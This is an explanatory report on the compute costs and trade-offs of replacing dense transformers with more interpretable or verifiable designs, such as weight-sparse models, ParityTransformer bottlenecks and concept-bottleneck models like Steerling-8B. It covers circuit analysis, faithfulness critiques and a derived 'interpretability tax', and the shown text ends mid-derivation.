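# Costs of switching frontier AI to more interpretable or verifiable architectures

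## What does it mean to switch to a more interpretable or verifiable architecture?

The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks, and nobody can fully explain how one of them reaches an answer. An engineer with a copy of the network can read every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabelled. There is also no known method for proving that a large network will behave well on inputs nobody has tried. Some researchers attribute these problems to the networks' design and propose other designs. An interpretable architecture lets people follow the computation that produces an output. A verifiable architecture lets someone prove mathematically that some part of the system's behaviour stays within stated limits. Switching would mean that a leading developer trains one of these architectures as its main product instead of the established kind of network.

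### How a dense transformer works

The established design is the transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for taking such models apart, describe the computation in roughly these steps:

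1. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. An attention block computes, for each token, a relevance score for every earlier token. It mixes information from those positions in proportion to the scores and adds the mixture to the token's vector.
3. A feed-forward block handles each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the vector. The numbers in the middle of this operation are the activations of the model's neurons.
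4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat through many layers, each with its own weights. At the end the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

In symbols, leaving out a normalisation step, layer $l$ computes

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \sigma(x^{l,\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the weight matrices and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the training text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and researchers commonly use it to compare one design with another.

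A transformer is dense when nearly all of its weights are nonzero, so each unit depends on almost every unit in the layer before. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which save compute by sending each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The weights inside each sub-network are still almost all nonzero, so *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) counts these models as dense too.

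### Superposition

Each of the steps above can be understood on its own, but it is often hard to say what a given neuron represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input that it tracks) in a layer than the layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present at once, the network represented the two most important ones in separate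 directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, the reading along its neighbour's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the neighbouring feature is absent. The network has to tolerate this interference or filter it out. Readings along the two farther directions are about −0.81, which the nonlinear function can set to zero. If features are rare, two of them are seldom active at once, so representing more features is worth the interference. The tradeoff improves in large networks, because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially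 with $n$.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must represent several features. It is less certain how far the toy results explain real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Gao and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesised cause of opacity. The hypothesis has nonetheless shaped the search for alternatives. If a dense model is a noisy, compressed imitation of a much larger network with few connections, researchers might be able to train something closer to that larger network directly.

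### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

Most interpretability research is post-hoc, meaning that it tries to explain a dense model after training without changing it. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether particular information can be recovered from the model's activations. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning.

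*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. They work at Guide Labs, which builds inherently interpretable models, so they have a stake in the argument, but the gap between presence and use is real. Some post-hoc methods narrow it by altering an internal component and measuring how the output changes. The results are more trustworthy, but so fine-grained that nobody has found a good way to combine them into an account of the whole model.

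An inherently interpretable model is designed to have parts that people can read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test: these parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that editing them directly changes the output. Madsen and colleagues also require that an explanation predict the effect of an edit to within a set tolerance, that training include edits of that kind, that the human-readable labels be accurate, and that the labelled parts account for a minimum share of each prediction, with the remainder reported. They note that a model can meet all these requirements while most of its neurons and attention heads remain obscure.

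### Reading a model and proving something about it

Proposals for safer architectures often treat interpreting a model and proving something about its behavior as one goal, but the two require different work.

In a small model trained on Python code, Gao and colleagues found the circuit (the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour) that determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes. It did, and long lists caused the same mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Reading the circuit exposed a flaw that testing might have missed, but it did not show that the model had no other flaws.

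A proof would give assurance about a model's behavior, within limits. It states that for every input $x$ in the set $X$, the output $f(x)$ satisfies $\varphi$. This requires a specification, the precise statement $\varphi$, and a verifier, a program that checks the proof. Both are hard to produce for a language model. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmless answer, and each unit in the network may multiply the number of cases the verifier has to consider.

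In a very small model, interpretability and verifiability go together. Rudin gives a complete model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can read this model and prove that it will never predict arrest for a 30-year-old with a clean record. In larger models, one property can exist without the other. Someone may understand a circuit well without having proved anything about it, and a verifier can certify the output of an entirely opaque network.

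### Four families of proposals

In a weight-sparse model, each neuron has few connections, so people can trace them. Gao and colleagues trained such transformers by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step; in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. The whole circuit for choosing the right closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights, a substantial fraction of which can be explained individually. Activation sparsity instead limits how many units are active on any given input, though the connections between them may be plentiful. Gao, Meng and colleagues sort readable language models by five design principles and place both forms of sparsity under latent sparsity induction.

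Concept-based and modular models apply three more of those principles. Under concept alignment, the designer inserts a concept bottleneck, a layer that maps the input $x$ to human-readable concepts $c$, from which the model must predict the output $y$. Since no list of concepts covers everything in language, most such language models add an unlabelled side channel, which preserves performance but weakens the guarantee that predictions depend on the labelled concepts. Representational decomposability means keeping different kinds of meaning in separate parts of the model's vectors, for instance one vector for each sense of a word. Explicit modularisation divides the model into components with distinct jobs. Mixtures of experts are divided this way, but their designers usually tune the routing to spread the load evenly, so a developer who wants interpretable experts has to train for that separately.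 The fifth principle, functional transparency, requires each mathematical operation to be understandable on its own, as in a model that adds up one curve per input variable. It suits small models best. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single learned number on each connection with a learned curve that a person can plot. According to work cited in the same survey, they often become slow to run, unstable in training and less accurate than standard networks as they grow.

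Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logic. In a common arrangement, a language model proposes a mathematical proof or a piece of code, and a conventional program checks it and rejects it if it is wrong. The network can remain as dense and hard to interpret as before. Confidence in the output comes from the checker and covers only the properties that someone has managed to specify in a formal language.

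The most ambitious family of architectures pairs a world model with a verifier. The world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. Before the system acts, the verifier checks a proof that the action meets the specification according to the world model. The aim is to guarantee consequences in the world, which a proof about text or code does not do. That guarantee depends on whether the world model is right.

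### Must a readable model be a worse one?

A switch would be easy to recommend if readable models performed just as well. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that in many settings they do, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American parole and bail decisions that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the short list of rules quoted above had rates of true and false predictions similar to those of COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%, while seeing what a model was doing and correcting the data accordingly brought significant gains.

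She also has a theoretical reason to expect this. Finite, noisy data often allow many models to predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple model.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand; it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and it might be quite readable if published. The overall argument is still persuasive for tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of prior offences, already has a clear meaning.

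In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) separate tabular data from "raw" data such as images, sound and text, in which a single pixel or word is of little use alone. They grant that neural networks have the advantage on raw data and that interpretability has to mean something different there. They deny that there is a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, citing image classifiers that became more interpretable without losing accuracy. But they accept that requiring sparsity almost always reduces accuracy, and one family of interpretable language models relies on sparsity.

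*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) interprets Rudin as saying that people can build an equally accurate transparent model if they put in the time, effort and expert knowledge needed to tailor it to a specific problem. But a general-purpose language model has to write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions with the same weights, and nobody can hand-build a short list of rules for all of that. Rudin's argument therefore shows that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, but researchers still need to measure whether it holds for language models.

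### What a switch costs

The measurement needs a unit. The interpretability tax, $T$, is the compute that an interpretable design needs to reach a given loss $L$, divided by the compute that a dense design needs to reach the same loss:

$$T(L) = \frac{C_{\text{interpretable}}(L)}{C_{\text{dense}}(L)}$$

A value of 1 means that a readable model needs no extra compute to match the performance of a standard one, and a value of 10 means that it needs ten times as much. Published estimates vary widely. Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, while Madsen and colleagues claim a small, fixed penalty for a concept bottleneck.

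$T$ depends on $L$, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one. Suppose that, above some irreducible minimum, the loss falls with compute as $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the dense design and $B\,C^{-\beta}$ for the interpretable one. Solving each for $C$ and dividing gives

$$T(L) = \frac{B^{1/\beta}}{A^{1/\alpha}}\; L^{\,1/\alpha - 1/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $L$ drops out and the tax is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the tax grows as models improve. For illustration, if $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.045$, halving the loss requires about a million times more compute for the dense design and multiplies the tax by almost five. How $T$ changes with scale therefore matters as much as its value in any one experiment.

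The tax is only one part of the switching cost. A developer would also have to rebuild the tools, code and skills that it has fitted to dense models. Rudin made a related complaint in 2018, that researchers learned deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that the standard software gave interpretable methods little support. Switching would also take months or years, during which competitors would keep improving the established design. Extra money can cover a tax in compute, but it is much less reliable for making up lost time.

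All three parts may grow the longer a developer waits, an instance of the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

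## How much more compute do sparse models need?

Published estimates of the compute sparse models need range from about 8 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models. The multiple depends mostly on what the designers make sparse. Removing most of the connections between neurons gives the clearest circuits but takes by far the most compute. Limiting how many features are active at once takes much less compute but leaves more of the model unexplained. Researchers have tried both approaches only on models far smaller than today's leading products, so the estimates are a poor guide to how much compute a switch would need unless the multiple holds steady or falls as models grow.

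### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small transformer, similar to the company's 2019 language model GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights, keeping the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix. The optimiser kept adjusting the zeroed weights, so a lost connection could return if its weight grew large enough. The fraction kept started at 100% and fell steadily to its target over roughly the first half of training.

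With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a handful of places, which leaves the model little room to spread one concept across many neurons. The researchers also mildly limit activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at each point. They keep one part of the model dense, a table that scores how likely each token is to follow the previous one. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

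To test whether the result is readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=". For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They attached a switch to every node, where a node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point at which a block reads from or writes to the token's vector. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. They then ran a second round of optimisation to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

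A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The 12-node circuit mentioned earlier chooses the closing mark in two steps. The first feed-forward block produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is due to close, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from that position. The model then predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

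The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find the circuit by following the connections, without knowing in advance what task to look for. They are less hopeful about the bracket-counting circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out of their description add another 1,217. They analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

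On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training distribution. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits only because it does less. The researchers also deleted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the model contained no complete backup.

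### Why the tax on sparse weights is so high

Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the compute covers both training and running a sparse model. A developer that spent its usual budget on a weight-sparse model would get roughly the capability of a dense model made with 0.1% to 1% of that budget.

Better engineering might remove some of this extra compute. Many neurons stop activating during training, and the method for choosing which connections to keep is probably far from optimal. But the optimiser still has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, and scattered zeros save little work on graphics processors, which are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The researchers conclude that models with irregular sparsity will never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones and are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

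The team says it wants to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in dense models. It does not propose such models as products. Leo Gao wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method comes at "a terrible cost". He wrote that having to train a readable model from scratch is a drawback, but that he accepts it because the circuits come out so clean.

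The range of 100 to 1,000 also depends on how sparse the model is. Allowing more nonzero weights improves the model's predictions but enlarges its circuits, and continuing to add them would eventually produce a dense model that needs no extra compute. Comparing how much compute two designs need therefore makes sense only if the comparison also covers how interpretable each one is.

A developer might reduce the extra compute by keeping only part of the model sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a small model with a sparse reasoning core and a dense output head, and claims that this design loses less capability than fully sparse training. The paper attributes the design to Jacob Drori, but his own post about the model does not mention a dense head or compare the model with a fully sparse one, so the claim has no measurement to support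 it. The dense table of token pairs in Gao and colleagues' models is better evidence for partial sparsity because it improved the loss. The table stays readable because it does one simple thing, but a dense head that did more might hide the computation people wanted to inspect.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and make the activations sparse. Anthropic tried a mild version in 2022 with softmax linear units, which replace the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward block with one that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. A larger share of neurons then responded to a single concept, and the model predicted text about as well as before. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness that *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) also points out: a neuron that responds to several concepts may activate more weakly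 but still respond to all of them.

Korznikov and colleagues set a hard limit instead. In each feed-forward block of their model, only the eight most active neurons out of 8,192 pass on a signal. They trained 35 versions on short children's stories, varying the width $M$ of the block (as a multiple of the length of the token's vector) and the number $K$ of neurons allowed to fire, and found that the loss followed

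$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a block about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Matching a fully dense model took eight times the width: the sparse model with $M=32$ performed about as well as a dense one with $M=4$ trained on the same amount of text. By a rough count, each layer of the sparse model does five to six times as much arithmetic as a layer of the dense one, or about three times as much if the software skips inactive neurons.

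The sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model of equal loss (random guessing would give 50%). The extracted circuits had a median of 12 neurons, but each accounts for the model's prediction on only one prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover every example of a task, which is harder. The sparse model has only five layers and can handle little beyond children's stories, so the result doesn't show whether a useful product would need as little extra compute.

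### Computing features on the chip

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Its ParityTransformer has a sparse bottleneck before every feed-forward block. The bottleneck rewrites the incoming vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and the block receives only that combination.

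Storing such dictionaries takes a lot of memory, because each feature needs its own direction, a list of 2,048 numbers in the larger model, and each of the 24 layers has 32,768 features. With ordinary stored dictionaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would have grown to 4.5 billion parameters and trained about three times more slowly than a dense one. A version with a bigger dictionary ran out of memory.

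Mack and colleagues avoid the storage by computing each direction from the feature's serial number whenever the model needs it. They write the serial number $i$ in binary. For each of the $d$ coordinates of the direction, a fixed rule picks out some of the binary digits and counts the ones among them. An even count gives a plus sign and an odd count a minus sign, which is the parity in the model's name. In symbols,

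$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathcal{R}\big(M\,\text{bits}(i)\big)$$

where $M$ is now a small fixed table of zeros and ones, the multiplication keeps only whether each sum is even or odd, and $\mathcal{R}$ turns those results into signs. For $d = 2{,}048$ the table has 22 columns, and it fits in the fastest memory on the chip.

The directions also have to interfere with one another as little as possible. Mack and colleagues borrowed a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes (Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, suggested it to them) and proved that the overlap between any two features is at most

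$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

or about 0.04 for the larger model. Neighbouring features in the five-feature toy model described earlier overlapped by 0.31.

Checking all 32,768 features for every token would be slow, so the search runs in two stages. The first keeps the 16 strongest of 2,048 basic features, each of which is one coordinate of the vector. The second scores only features linked to those 16 and keeps another 32, so each token passes through the bottleneck as 48 active features. Nobody assigns the features meanings beforehand. The design relies on the hypothesis that training will attach meanings to almost any large set of nearly perpendicular directions.

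### Where the figure of 8 to 14 comes from

Mack and colleagues estimate that the ParityTransformer costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar capability at 1.3 billion parameters. The estimate combines two measurements. A parity model needs more text to reach a given loss, and it takes longer to process each token on the same hardware. The larger parity model trained on 20 billion tokens and reached a loss of 2.808. A dense model of the same shape reached 2.828, which is within 1%, after 3.0 billion. The ratio is 6.7. Multiplying ratios like this one by the slowdown per token gives the tax:

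| Parity model | Tokens, parity against dense | Ratio | Slowdown per token | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two-stage search | 20 billion against 3.0 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 | about 8 |
| 0.2 billion parameters, two-stage search | 20 billion against 2.13 billion | 9.4 | 1.47 | about 14 |
| 0.2 billion parameters, three-stage search | 20 billion against 2.13 billion | 9.4 | 2.06 | about 19 |

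Only the first row compares like with like at 1.3 billion parameters, and it gives 8. The paper does not show the calculation behind 14. That figure could be the smaller model's tax, or the product of the larger model's token ratio and the smaller model's worst slowdown, which is also 14. Either way, the upper end of the range relies on measurements from the smaller model.

Even with 8 times the compute, the bottleneck makes less of the model interpretable than weight sparsity does. It ensures that each feed-forward block uses only information in the 48 features, but the weights inside the block are still dense and the attention blocks have no bottleneck. When Mack and colleagues tried adding one to the attention blocks, the loss was similar but the features became harder to interpret.

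They compared the features with those that sparse autoencoders extract from a trained dense model. On three well-studied tasks, such as predicting whether "he" or "she" follows an occupation, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer parity features than autoencoder features. However, automatically written descriptions fitted the parity features less well. The larger model they used for these tests was a slightly different version, with extra training objectives to make its features more distinct. Its loss was a little worse, at 2.842, and it scored 26% on predicting the last word of a passage, against 29% for the dense baseline. The most readable version therefore probably needs somewhat more than 8 times as much compute to match a dense model.

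### Does the tax change as models grow?

The ParityTransformer's compute multiple is 14 at 0.2 billion parameters and 8 at 1.3 billion, but the two results differ in more than model size, so the drop may not be due to size alone. If the multiple did keep falling with size, a large enough model would be readable with almost no extra compute.

Reaching a given loss with the least compute requires balancing model size against the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb for dense models is about 20 tokens per parameter. Both parity models trained on 20 billion tokens, which is about 100 tokens per parameter for the small one. A bigger parity model could probably have reached the same loss with less compute, so the small model's tax looks too high. The large dense baseline trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter. A smaller dense model trained on more text could probably have matched it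 with less compute, so the large model's tax looks too low. These two distortions could account for the whole apparent decline in the tax.

Another feature of the set-up had the opposite effect, making the small model's tax lower than it would have been with a better-planned dense baseline. The small baseline stopped about a fifth of the way through its planned training, before the optimiser had begun to take smaller steps, which is when the loss usually drops fastest. At the larger size, a dense run that stopped early in this way needed 6.82 billion tokens to reach the target, while the run that Mack and colleagues had planned around that target needed 3.0 billion. Two sizes are too few to show how much of the difference each effect explains.

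The slowdown per token is more promising. At the larger size, it fell from 1.47 to 1.22 with the two-stage search and from 2.06 to 1.55 with the three-stage search, presumably because the ordinary matrix multiplications grow faster than the work inside the bottleneck. But the number of features was the same at both sizes. Mack and colleagues cite a report of up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. A bottleneck for a model like that would probably need a much larger dictionary and more search stages, and an extra stage made training slower at both sizes.

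Keeping a weight-sparse model's circuits equally small as the model grows would probably require a rising multiple of a dense model's compute, though experiments by Gao and colleagues do not show how fast that multiple would rise. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, but every widening takes more compute because it adds zeros for the hardware to process. Training on more text, the usual way to improve a model, lowered the loss but tended to make the circuits larger. They also report difficulty in scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

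### Does a small circuit amount to understanding?

The extra compute is justified only if the circuits describe what the model really does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a strict test of this. If a node is irrelevant to a task, replacing its value with any value it takes in ordinary use should not affect the model's performance on that task. Their pruning method only replaces the value with its average, which is an easier test to pass.

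Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of his three tasks, but on the third only some did, and by less. He then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentions a woman's name and "is" if it mentions a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she". The method can evidently produce a small circuit for a behaviour that the model never learned, by deleting whatever interferes with that behaviour.

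Another of Drori's tests shows the practical danger that a pruned circuit can give a clear but wrong explanation of the full model's behaviour. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so matching the gender of the first name worked as well as choosing the opposite of the second. Drori then tried sentences in which both names had the same gender, where only matching the first name gives the right answer. The full model completed 81% of them correctly, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero, so they were not following the same rule.

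Drori's circuits differ somewhat from Gao and colleagues' because he switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. With averages, he needed about 100 nodes for a simple task, matching a pronoun to a name. He stresses that his results are evidence against the pruning method and leave open whether sparse training is worthwhile. But the 16-fold reduction in circuit size also depends on pruning, and he recommends measuring it again with a method that passes faithfulness tests.

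*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids task-specific pruning by examining one weight at a time. The researchers delete a weight and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from". To test the rule on new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Under their strictest criterion, the rules worked for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

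This is good evidence that sparse training changes the model itself, regardless of pruning's faults. But the rules provide only a modest understanding, because they describe when a weight matters without explaining what it computes, and most nonzero weights have no rule that passes. Some of those weights may have a role that the rules cannot express, since almost all the rules depend only on a word and its immediate neighbours.

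The behaviours that worry safety researchers are much more complicated than closing a string. When Gao and colleagues announced their results, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers expect that such circuits would be enormous even in good conditions, and that people might need other AI systems to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case a developer could use all the extra compute and still have a model that nobody can understand.

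## What do concept-based and modular language models give up?

Concept-based language models seem to need much less extra compute than sparse ones, because they leave most of the network unchanged. They add a layer near the output that breaks each prediction down into topics, many of them named. A reader can see which topics made a word more likely, but not how the network arrived at those topics. Modular designs divide the network's interior, which could explain more, but the evidence for them comes from very small models.

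### Predicting through named concepts

In the concept bottleneck introduced earlier, the output $y$ depends on the input $x$ only through scores $c$ for labelled concepts:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A bird classifier built this way might have to score "red wings" and "hooked beak" before naming a species. If it names the wrong one, a user can look for the faulty score, correct it and have the model predict again.

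The side channel that language models add, written $u$, holds unlabelled concepts whose meanings emerge during training. Training also penalises overlap between these concepts and the labelled ones.

Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs, has a module with both channels between the transformer's last layer and the output head, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. The module gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept. Adding up the results splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

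$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum over labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the sum over unlabelled ones and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output head is linear. It scores a token $y$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so the score $\ell_y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives a single concept's share as its activation times the dot product of its vector with $W_y$. This involves no estimation, unlike most post-hoc methods.

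In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, the model is choosing between "dose", with $W = (1, 0.5)$, and "joke", with $W = (-0.5, 1)$.

| Part of the final vector | Activation × concept vector | Adds to "dose" | Adds to "joke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept "medicine" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | 1.80 | −0.90 |
| Labelled concept "humour" | 0.1 × (0, 2) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
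| Remainder | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Total | (2.5, 0.6) | 2.80 | −0.65 |

The gap between the two scores is 3.45, which makes "dose" about 32 times as likely as "joke" ($e^{3.45}$). Setting "medicine" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged cuts the gap to 0.75, which makes "dose" only about twice as likely.

The table would still add up exactly if the labels were wrong. If someone replaced the "medicine" vector with an arbitrary one called "gardening", the remainder would change to keep the total the same. Whether a concept's contribution matches its label therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

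### Labelling a trillion tokens

Training on concepts requires text labelled with concepts, and no suitable dataset existed. Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each one. They then grouped about half a billion tags into 33,732 concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. A smaller model applied these labels to the whole corpus of about 11 billion chunks. By a rough estimate, that last step took 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B.

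The team also checked whether people recognise the concepts by showing volunteers only the words most typical of each one. Volunteers judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, raters who did not know where each name came from gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The names evidently fit the words, but the study did not test whether the trained network uses the concepts as the names suggest.

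A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model has to work out which tokens express the concept. If $k_t$ is the concept's activation at token $t$, the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75. Training pushes this number towards 1 for the concepts on the chunk's label.

Steerling-8B is also a diffusion language model, a departure from the standard design that is unrelated to its use of concepts. It starts from a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because it trains the model on text with missing words, which makes it meaningful to ask how an output would change if a word in the prompt were absent. They pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 graphics processors for about three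 weeks, and then trained it on another 150 billion.

### How large is the penalty?

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6% over seven tests, against an average of 57.8% for the six other models. It beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was larger after each developer had tuned its model to follow instructions. On a different set of tests, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, while the three strongest peers scored between 51.7% and 55.4%.

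These scores don't measure how much the concept module alone lowers performance. Steerling-8B had less compute than its peers, and all but one of them generate text left to right. Most of the peers' scores come from other developers' reports, which may have used different test procedures. Some of the shortfall also came from the team's mistake of gradually hiding more of the text during pretraining. This had worked in small trials, but at full scale the model lost about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Later training more than recovered the loss.

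The scaling experiments are a better test, because they compare models with and without the module on the same kind of backbone. Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models of many sizes and fitted a power law to the best loss at each compute budget. They conclude that the module causes a small offset in loss that stays fixed with scale. They describe the runs as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list span a factor of only about 17 for the plain models and 31 for the concept models. Steerling-8B used 760 times as much compute as the largest plain runs, and nobody trained a plain model at its scale for comparison.

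The offset is a change in the exponent of the power law. For left-to-right models the exponent rose from 0.060 to 0.070 when the module was added, and for diffusion models it rose from 0.053 to 0.072. In the formula for the interpretability tax given earlier, a difference in exponents makes the tax change with scale. With the left-to-right figures,

$$T(L) \propto L^{\,1/0.060 \,-\, 1/0.070} \approx L^{\,2.4}$$

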